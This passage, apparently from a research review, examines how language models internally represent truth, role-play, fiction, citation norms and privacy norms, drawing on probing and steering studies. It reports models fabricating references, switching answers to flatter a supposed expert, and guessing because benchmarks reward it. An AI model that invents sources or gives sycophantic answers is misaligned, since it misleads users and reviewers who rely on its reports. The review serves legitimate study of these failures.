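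In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect something the model has learned. Four kinds of probe perfectly separated true from false statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 1.0), but scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in a copy of the model with random weights. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, a test that some earlier probes had failed. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and beat chance on all six with the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models encode truth more consistently, though a probe can beat chance and still make many errors.

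A single line may not be enough to capture how a model represents truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Bürger and colleagues that truth takes up a plane, because models also encode whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In the small models the paper itself examines, a single line captured less of the available information when the model knew fewer of the facts.

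*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how a truth direction can develop in a one-layer toy model trained to predict words. Each training text contains two statements, and either both are true or both are random. If the first is true, the model can predict the second with more confidence, and a truth direction develops that adjusts this confidence. Truth here is a property of the whole text, so the direction resembles a context label for reliable writing. But that can't be the full explanation, because a truth direction could also form when every training text was true.

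Context affects truth directions in real models too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that instructing a model to judge correctness changed the geometry of its truth directions and how well probes carried over to other data. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how earlier sentences affect the score of a later one. For example, "The children are wet" should become more probable after "Four children are playing in some water".

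On a set of school science questions, one of their probes for Llama-2-7B gave statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. These shifts are sensible, but replacing the premises with random characters, which have no bearing on a statement's truth, moved the probability about as far, on average, as the real premises did.

### Opposite day

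Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a truth direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activation at the answer. This let them see how the model encodes an answer that it would never give itself. They trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones and summarised its performance with a margin score:

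margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on the question about sound, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores were swapped, it would subtract 3. A negative margin means wrong answers now lie towards the "factual" end of the line.

Lampinen and colleagues then told Gemma that it was opposite day and asked it to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The prompt also included a scripted reply in which Gemma agreed, followed by two example answers, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The gap between right and wrong answers to new questions shrank substantially after the instruction and agreement, and became negative after the examples. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed, and both reversals occurred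 in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B as well.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction may have tracked which behaviour was correct rather than which answer was true. Post-training rewards factual answers, so giving the true answer is the correct behaviour until someone changes the rules. If so, the direction would be close to a norm representation, tracking a and not t, because the rule changed while the model was still answering quiz questions.

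But the margin reversed only when the prompt included examples, and examples show which answers are likely to come next as well as which ones the user wants. A direction that tracked only the likely answer would also have reversed, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction represented a requirement.

Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together to find a direction that tracked factual truth in both. They counted an answer as factual only if it was really true, whatever the game required, and used the resulting direction in the rest of their main experiments. Gemma answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly on opposite day, compared with 99.0% normally. The new direction shows that its activations still carried information about which answer was true when it gave the false one.

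### Role-play and stories

Even the more robust direction reversed in some conversations. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma the script of an existing conversation in which a language model discusses its own consciousness. In another script, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither script, but the prompts presented the model's lines as Gemma's own. At various points, the researchers tested general science questions and questions about the conversation's topic.

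The margin for science questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Identity, such as whether it is a language model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
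| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

A conversation that Gemma really had about consciousness produced a similar reversal, so the effect didn't depend on borrowed scripts. The reversal also didn't last. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid part of the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed.

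Stories had a much weaker effect than the role-play. In these conversations, a user asked for a science fiction story, the model's turn contained one, and the user then asked questions. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explicit pretence explains the difference between role-play and stories.

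This fits the norms of fiction, which permit invention in the story but not in the answer when a reader later asks whether anyone lives in the sun. However, the stories differed from the role-play in more than explicitness. In the role-play, the model had made the disputed claims in earlier turns, in the first person and in the same conversational form as the test. There were also only two stories, and the researchers measured the activations after each one had ended. The result suggests that a story's inventions don't carry over into later answers, but it doesn't show how the model encodes them while writing.

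These measurements also don't show that the direction affects what the model writes, because the researchers took them after supplying the answer. In a separate steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used activations from just before the answer. Adding their vector pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakra questions when there was no earlier conversation, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the vector had similar effects in both settings. So a vector that makes a model more truthful in an article may not do the same in a story.

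### Several kinds of truth

A truth direction found with capital cities might not apply to ethics or to novels. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C
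- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, based on judgments of whether an action is wrong

For all but the ethical examples, the prompt was "Please tell me a fact", and the statement appeared as the model's reply. Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others.

They did much worse on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert favoring a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie.

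The other kind, expectation-inverted lying, is closer to fiction. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that still tracked truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have one near 1. The observed AUROC of about 0.55 fits neither. The prompt seems to have largely removed the separation between true and false statements along the probe's direction, much as Gemma's margin shrank after the opposite-day instruction and before the examples.

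Some information about truth remained, though. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on the expectation-inverted statements and tested it on the five ordinary kinds, its AUROC was about 0.28. This is well below chance (0.5), so the probe tended to rank false statements above true ones. It had learned that order from the pretence, where the false statements were the "honest" ones, and the order partly carried over to ordinary facts. The probe must therefore have used some information that distinguishes true from false in both settings.

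A probe trained on all kinds of data did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction alongside narrower ones. But to succeed on their labels, the general probe has to rank true statements higher among ordinary facts and false statements higher in the pretence. It therefore tracks something closer to a than to t. It may also be a sum of narrower directions that the model itself never combines, since the probe was fitted to the labels.

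Steering gives some support to that suspicion. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues extracted a general direction, removed the information that the different kinds of data shared, and extracted a separate direction for each kind from what was left. They then added each direction while the model answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

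The narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the narrow directions mostly made the model more confident in answers it already favoured. The general direction was also at a disadvantage because it mixed factual truth with sycophancy, and the test covered only facts. Still, a direction that works well for detecting falsehood may have little to do with how the model avoids it.

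### Speaking as Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should say that light travels through the ether, because physicists of his time believed it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such statements also start to look true inside the model. They used ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each they compared two sets of 120 statements:

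- era-believed statements, which are false but which the person would have accepted, such as the one about the ether
- era-false statements, which are on similar topics and which the person would also have rejected

The statements in both sets are false today, so a probe should separate them if it tracks what the character would say, but not if it tracks only truth.

Sturgeon and colleagues set up the characters with a prompt, with biographical facts in the context, or by fine-tuning (further training) the model on 300 answers in character. They also tried Open Character Training, a more thorough method that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

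They then measured how far the scores of false statements moved towards those of true ones, on a scale where 0 is the average for known falsehoods and 1 is the average for known truths. To test behaviour, they had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it defended the claim.

| Training | False statements measured | Movement in Llama 3.3 70B | Movement in Qwen 3 8B | Claims defended by Llama |
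| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on a character | Era-believed | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | Era-believed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56%, across 13 kinds of statement |

Fine-tuning produced a convincing Darwin but did not make his errors look true. Llama adopted the characters' identities in 98% of answers, but false claims that people of the era believed scored only 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims that people accepted at the time. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim but stayed in character.

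The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct than it appears, because the statements differ. Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training using equal amounts of data, about 7,000 examples, with Ada Lovelace as the character. The movement in Llama was 0.17 for the character and 0.44 for emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment still had the larger effect, but more character training can evidently move the model by more than 0.05.

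Another of their measurements seems to tell a different story. Giving the model a character lowered the scores of almost all statements, true ones included, but it lowered the era-believed falsehoods less than the era-false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

gap = (change for era-believed) − (change for era-false)

For Llama, the gap was 0.93 with fine-tuning and 0.86 with a prompt, and it was positive for all 15 characters with both methods. These figures are on the probe's raw scale, where the distance between false and true isn't 1. On a scale calibrated so that era-false statements score 0 and era-true statements score 1, the gap with fine-tuning was only 0.08, measured at another layer. The character therefore shifts the truth score only slightly towards what he would have believed.

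### Why the two sets of results differ

Role-play reversed the order of true and false answers in Gemma, but when Llama played Darwin, the ether stayed on the false side. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| | Gemma's conversations | Llama's historical characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose turn contains the statement | The model's | The user's |
| Where researchers read the activation | At "Yes" or "No" | At the last token of a full statement |
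| Statements tested | Answers about the conversation's topic, often about the model itself | Claims about the world that fit the character's time |
| What the context had already said | The model's turns had made similar claims | The character's identity, era and knowledge, or his biography |
| Result reported | Whether right answers score above wrong ones | How close false statements come to true ones |

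Part of the difference may come from whether the statement is in the model's turn or the user's. When the answer is in the model's turn, the activation at "Yes" can reflect whether the speaker should have given that answer. A statement in the user's turn doesn't commit the model to anything, so even a model playing Darwin has no reason to encode it as the right thing for Darwin to say. But the choice of turn is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they used a method that puts the statement in the model's turn.

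The position of the activation may matter more. The meaning of "Yes" depends on the question, so the model has to encode it in relation to the exchange so far. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" can be understood on its own, and the claim probably appeared in the model's training data in texts that describe the theory as obsolete.

The choice of statements also matters. "Do you experience qualia?" asks about subjective experience, and if "you" refers to a conscious character, "Yes" is true within the role. The margin can then reverse without any change in what the model encodes about real language models. Statements about the ether don't have this ambiguity. The explanation works less well for claims about the power of chakras, which don't depend on who is speaking. But the chakra conversation had already presented such claims as true, and earlier assertions can move later statements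 along a truth direction. Schouten and colleagues found signs that instruction training makes a model more likely to accept such assertions as true.

The two studies nearly agree on the most comparable statements. Gemma's science questions kept their margin throughout both role-plays, and Llama's ordinary facts and falsehoods stayed in the right order under the character prompts. Researchers could test the remaining difference by asking the Darwin character whether light needs an ether and reading the activation at "Yes".

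### False, true in the story, and allowed

The evidence that models represent "false" separately from "allowed here" comes mainly from cases where a model outputs a false statement that its activations still represent as false. Examples are Gemma playing opposite day, once the probe has been trained to ignore the game, and models playing the historical characters. Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for a separate direction for what a character would endorse. A probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

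That number is weak evidence for separation, because Ying and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of truth could have a cosine similarity near zero even when a probe for one worked almost perfectly on another. A better argument is that the ordinary truth probe gave the two sets nearly the same average score before the model took on a character. But the endorsement probe may have learned to distinguish outdated theories from invented errors, which it could do whether or not the model was playing Darwin. The probe therefore doesn't establish that the model encodes what the role permits.

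Other results suggest that the two are merged, at least along the directions researchers usually find. The original truth direction in Gemma followed the rules of opposite day, and probes for ordinary truth stopped working when Llama had to pretend to be dishonest. The role-plays are stronger evidence because the direction that reversed in them had already passed the opposite-day test. So a probe can keep working under one kind of permitted falsehood and fail under another. If researchers train a truth probe on articles and use it to show that a model "believes" its own stories, they may be detecting only that the stories are acceptable.

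A true/false scale also leaves out the distinction between being true and being true in a story. "Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story, and Llama's probes treated it much like an ordinary truth. The prompt had asked for a fact, so the statement was a real claim about a famous book, and denying it would be a mistake, as Searle's account of fiction allows. Such statements are also common in training text, while their negations are rare, so the good transfer from facts to fiction could reflect familiarity. It doesn't show that a model has any state for permission to invent.

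Statements about *Peter Pan* may not belong on the same true-or-false scale as statements about Paris. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about fictional cities, medicines and words as neither true nor false, because they refer to things that don't exist. Under those labels, a probe that scored "Peter Pan can fly" as true would be wrong.

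*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asks a separate question, whether the thing named exists. It asks a model whether an entity is real or fictional and computes

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

from the probabilities of the next word. After the two kinds of training that the paper tests, models still separated known fiction from real things about as well as the original model did, and p(e) for real things stayed around 0.95. This measures outputs and not activations, but it shows that a model can have learned that a character is fictional as well as what is true in his story. The paper also tests newly invented entities, which are closer to Hollis than Peter Pan is. A model can't recognise Hollis from training as a figure in a known book. At most, it can lack any record of him.

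For the ornithologist's lecture, a model could encode Hollis as nonexistent, his dawns in the car park as true in the story, and the invention as permitted. There is fairly good evidence that models maintain a distinction between true and false for familiar facts, but much weaker evidence that they represent permission to invent. Even a model with a clear truth direction could have only a context label that makes falsity matter less in stories, with no representation of the rule. None of the three main studies measured activations while a model was making up part of an openly fictional story, which is when a representation of permission would have to affect what the model writes.

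## Citation: keeping the form of the norm without its substance

In the short story, Hollis does no harm. But if a model cites a 1974 paper by Hollis in the student's thesis paragraph, with a plausible title and page numbers, the reference looks right and breaks the norm. At least three different failures could produce it:

- Missing norm: nothing in the model represents that the sources in a thesis must exist. It writes references because thesis paragraphs usually contain them.
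- Missing knowledge: the model represents the requirement, but nothing in it indicates that Hollis's paper doesn't exist.
- Missing link: the model represents the requirement and its activations mark the paper as doubtful, but this doesn't change what it writes.

A model that lacks only knowledge should stop inventing sources once it can look them up, but a model that lacks the norm could search for Hollis, find nothing and cite him anyway. If the link is missing, the model might cite the paper and then admit, when asked, that it is doubtful.

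An obscure real paper can be as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one. Without a search tool, a model can at best cite the papers it recognises and leave a gap where it recognises none.

### How often models invent sources

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models to give 5, 10 or 15 references at a time from memory on 50 computer science topics. They checked each reference against OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, and had another model search the web for doubtful cases. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got every detail right in 10.5% of references when asked for five, and in 8.0% when asked for fifteen.

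Some of the rest were references to real papers with wrong details, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes from references to papers that don't exist. In the lists of fifteen, Qwen got 40% of titles right but only 13% of author lists, so at least 27% of its references had a correct title but the wrong authors.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercially available models in four fields and looked for their 69,557 citations in three databases. The share counted as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are overestimates because they include partial matches, and 71 of the 75 partial matches checked were real.

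Web search alone doesn't stop language models from inventing citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a cited web address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no record of it. By that measure, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent.

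For comparison, Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The studies use different tasks and definitions of invention, so their figures don't form a trend. None of them covers the strongest models of autumn 2026.

### Invented sources in papers

Researchers who use a model can check its references before submitting a paper, and many evidently do. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real titles are hard to find, so they used the share of missing titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science) and 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds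 published biomedical articles. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Other studies count papers with at least one invented reference, which gives higher percentages because a paper has dozens of references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) report results for the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers three conferences on language technology, and *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) covers computing education.

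| Papers | With at least one invented reference | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2026, submissions | 60 of 300 sampled (20%) | *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 of 17,842 (1.7%) | *HalluCitation Matters* |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | 2.3% | Denny and colleagues |

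The ICLR figure comes from a small sample of submissions, before reviewers had rejected any. Invented references at the SIGCSE symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

These figures reflect people's habits as well as models'. Reviewers also miss invented references. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references remained.

### What the rates can't show

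Models invent more references when their training data is likely to include less relevant text. All ten models Naser tested invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, which other texts mention more often. Naser also cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

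This pattern suggests missing knowledge, but a missing norm would produce it too. A model whose only standard for references was that they look plausible would still give real ones where it had memorised them, because it would produce those most readily. A better test is whether a model gives fewer references when it runs out of ones it has memorised. There is a hint of this in Naser's data. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates of invented references and also gave fewer references in total, about 3,300 and 3,600, while the other eight models each gave between 6,800 and 9,000. However, the GPT-5 models may have given fewer references simply because they write shorter answers.

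Chen and colleagues' experiment can't answer the question, because it required a fixed number of references in a fixed format. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that, so the models kept listing references after they could no longer recall them reliably, but the task gave them little opportunity to stop.

Rao and colleagues came closer to separating knowledge from the norm by giving models a tool that checks whether a web address works and letting them revise their answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three can evidently act on the information that a source is missing. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, so lack of information can't explain its failure.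 But the set-up was designed for correcting citations, so the successful models may have been following an instruction rather than a norm about sources.

### Whether models register that a name is unfamiliar

A model can't have a missing link unless its activations carry some sign that a source is doubtful. The early evidence for such a sign came from models' answers. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, questioned models about references they had produced. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references but often recalled the correct authors for real ones.

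Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 for a sign of whether the model could recall facts about an entity. They classed a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that were active almost exclusively on one group. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

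Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the small chat version of Gemma refuse nearly every question, even about famous people. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The amplification was very strong, about twice the size of the activations, so the removal is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction. The autoencoders had been trained on the version of Gemma without post-training, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training connected an existing detector of unfamiliar names to refusal.

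*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises a related 2025 result by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusing to answer appears to be the default. Features meaning roughly "can't answer" are active when the model replies as an assistant, but features for familiar names suppress them. If this happens when the model doesn't know the answer, it makes one up. In one example, it recognised a researcher's name and named a paper that the researcher hadn't written.

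That mechanism could help explain who gets credited in invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that the real people named as authors in invented references had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references. A famous name may make the model less cautious without helping it recall a real title. But famous names are also more probable continuations of a citation, so they would appear often even without this mechanism.

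In their own experiment, Itai and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly, using 64 pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about the invented *Starlight Reverie*. Steering Qwen3-4B, a small open model, along the direction from real to invented names made it decline to answer more often, and steering it the opposite way made it decline less often.

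Itai and colleagues also found directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, which partly overlapped with the one for unknown names. At first, Qwen didn't recall a film character called Susie Trenton and gave no definite answer about who played her. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Harmful requests and unknown names have little in common except that the model should decline both, so the overlap may encode "decline this" rather than "unfamiliar". It could be part of a representation of the norm, or only a habit of declining. The researchers leave open what the directions mean.

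### From a warning sign to a written reference

All of these experiments put the unfamiliar name in the question. When a model writes a reference, it has no name to recognise until it has written one. An unknown-name feature that activates at the end of "Hollis" is too late to stop the model from writing that name, although it could still lead the model to add a warning.

Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-32B's activations to tell correct details in references from wrong ones, with a separate probe for each kind of detail, such as title, author or year. Each probe worked well on its own kind (AUROC 0.81 to 0.92) but performed close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). This is evidence against a single internal state that represents "this reference is wrong", though a wrong year and an invented paper are different errors, and the model might well represent them differently.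 The researchers also ran the probes on completed references, so the results don't show what the model had encoded when it chose the words.

To test for a causal role, the researchers picked out the neurons whose activity best predicted errors in each kind of detail, at most 224 out of 1.8 million. Amplifying the ones for titles fourfold cut title accuracy from 76% to 5%. Switching them off instead raised it to 83%, while switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 60%. The improvement is small, and each condition called for only 100 references. The neurons contribute to errors, but they may not represent that a source is missing, since they could just help the model produce plausible titles.

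Signs of doubt inside a model may also not show in its output. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a model's activations for real and invented names. The activations for real names reflected related facts, such as alternating current for Tesla, while those for invented names reflected only pieces of the name. Yet the model predicted a height for the invented Mount Silverhorn almost as confidently as for the real Mount Cook. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in only 25% of their wrong answers, compared with 11% of their right ones, a difference too small to be of much use to a reader.

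The clearest examples of a missing link come from old models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer questions and explain their answers. The explanations often contained false claims supporting an earlier mistake. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 87%, so the models had relevant knowledge that they hadn't used. However, the mistakes didn't involve references, and a later question may bring out knowledge that wasn't active while the model was writing.

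### Unfamiliar names in stories

A model writing a story need not stop at an unfamiliar name. If it represents that permission, the sign of unfamiliarity that makes it leave a gap in a thesis should not make it leave one when the story's ornithologist mentions Hollis. No published experiment appears to have tested this. *HalluLens* (2025) tests whether models decline questions about invented animals, medicines and businesses, but not what they do with such names in fiction. *HAD* (2025), which classifies models' factual errors, excludes creative fiction from its definition of fabrication.

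There is reason to expect the sign of an unfamiliar name to appear in stories, because Ferrando and colleagues' feature was active on plain statements, including one about watching *20 Angry Men*, as well as on questions. Models still write stories full of invented people, so the sign must not stop them there. The reason may have nothing to do with fiction. If post-training connected unfamiliar names to refusal mainly through questions, the connection might not work in any longer piece of writing. The same gap would then let a model freely invent people in stories, which is good, and sources in literature reviews, which is bad.

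Unfamiliarity is also the wrong test for whether a source is real, because fictional authors can be well known. In Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes writes a handbook on beekeeping. His name is familiar to any large model, but a student writing about bees can't cite him. Models have the knowledge to exclude such sources. One model in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, for example, gave well-known fictional things an average probability of only 0.002 of being real. To follow the citation norm, a model would have to use this knowledge as well as the sign for unfamiliar names.

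Researchers could amplify the unknown-name feature while a model writes different kinds of text, and record where it leaves a gap or adds a warning. The three explanations predict different results:

- Wording: the effect depends on cues such as academic vocabulary. The model hesitates over Hollis if the ornithologist's lecture has footnotes, but not if the student's thesis request reads like a text message.
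- Context label: the model hesitates in articles and not in stories, whatever a particular journal allows.
- Norm: the model hesitates wherever sources must exist, including a sincere afterword to a novel. It stops hesitating in an article if the prompt mentions that the journal's editors have voted to allow invented sources.

### Guessing because it pays

A model could represent the norm, register its own doubt and still invent a source because training rewarded guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues make the general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing pays only when

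p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > k / (1 + k)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and no answer scores zero, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight major benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that human raters, whose preferences shape post-training, often favour confident answers. A rater who doesn't check references may well prefer a list of ten references to one with seven references and three gaps.

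A model that invents references may still represent the norm that references should be real, just as a student who guesses in a multiple-choice exam knows that the examiners want true answers. But rewards for guessing don't show that the model represents the norm. They could have taught it to produce references despite its uncertainty, which would be a missing link, or they could have failed to teach it the norm at all.

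The problem probably doesn't start with rewards in post-training. Chen and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-30B with and without post-training. In lists of fifteen references, the version without it got 33% of titles right, and the post-trained version got 34%. The incentive account could still explain why post-training didn't fix the problem, although the fixed format gave both versions little chance to leave gaps.

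Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that raised the same topics without asking for references. Models may therefore invent references largely because users ask for them, as we would expect if training rewarded doing what users ask. A model that associates the word "references" with a list of names and dates would also behave this way.

Researchers could learn more by changing the stakes, telling a model that gaps carry no penalty but that a single invented source will make the thesis fail. If the model had been guessing because guessing was rewarded, it should now leave gaps, mostly where it would otherwise have invented a source. A model that can't tell real sources from invented ones might leave just as many gaps, but it would omit real sources about as often as invented ones. Well-placed gaps would show that the model can act on its uncertainty, but not that it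 represents the citation norm, because the requirement would have come from the prompt.

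## Privacy and cultural norms: the closest direct tests

In nearly all of a model's training text, research articles have real sources, so it is hard to change the kind of text without changing the requirement. Privacy and etiquette are easier to study because researchers can change the listener or the country, keep everything else the same, and know how the requirement should change. A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist but not with friends at a dinner party. In Indonesia, the host of a birthday party should put a wrapped present aside and open it later, while in some other countries guests expect the host to open it straight away. Two studies from 2026 made changes like these and looked at what happened inside the models.

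### Privacy depends on who tells whom

Most of this work on privacy starts from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. As *Say Something Else* (2026) summarises it, privacy isn't secrecy or control over information, but a matter of whether information flows in a way that suits the social context. The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle covers the terms of the exchange, such as a promise of confidentiality. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also includes the purpose. A privacy norm is then a function of the parameters:

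n(subject, sender, recipient, type, principle) = permitted or forbidden

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) gives the example of Steve, who tells his close friend Nancy that he is struggling with his sexual orientation. If Nancy tells Bob, she violates Steve's privacy. The secret is equally sensitive in both conversations, but the sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing have changed.

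Wang and colleagues looked for such norms in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They used templates to build 500 matched pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair involve the same person and the same information, but sharing the information is appropriate in only one. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a specialist, to plan treatment, or with friends at a dinner party. Each prompt asked the model to evaluate the practice and ended with "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". They saved the activation at the last token, just before the model would give its verdict.

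To extract directions from these activations, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the labels. On ConfAIde, an existing privacy benchmark, the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and the first three together reached 0.77. The linear probe reached 0.84 at its best layer.

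Wang and colleagues conclude that privacy norms take up several dimensions and that no single direction captures them. But a linear probe also uses a single direction, since it computes W·h + b, and it did better than three components. The first component may have failed because, by their description, they subtracted the average difference from every pair's difference before looking for the main direction of variation. The average difference is what the pairs have in common, so one would expect to find a state for "appropriate" there.

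The probe's transfer to ConfAIde is fairly good evidence that the activations contain information about whether a flow is appropriate. The paper has no baseline that only counts words, so it's unclear how much of this information the vocabulary alone would supply. In the templates, "dinner party" and "casual conversation" are strong clues to the right answer. Such phrases should help less on a benchmark with different wording, but words like "secret" could still be useful in both. The right answers are also less certain than in a test of facts, because people often disagree about what violates privacy, as *Say Something Else* points out.

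### Encoding the inputs to a norm

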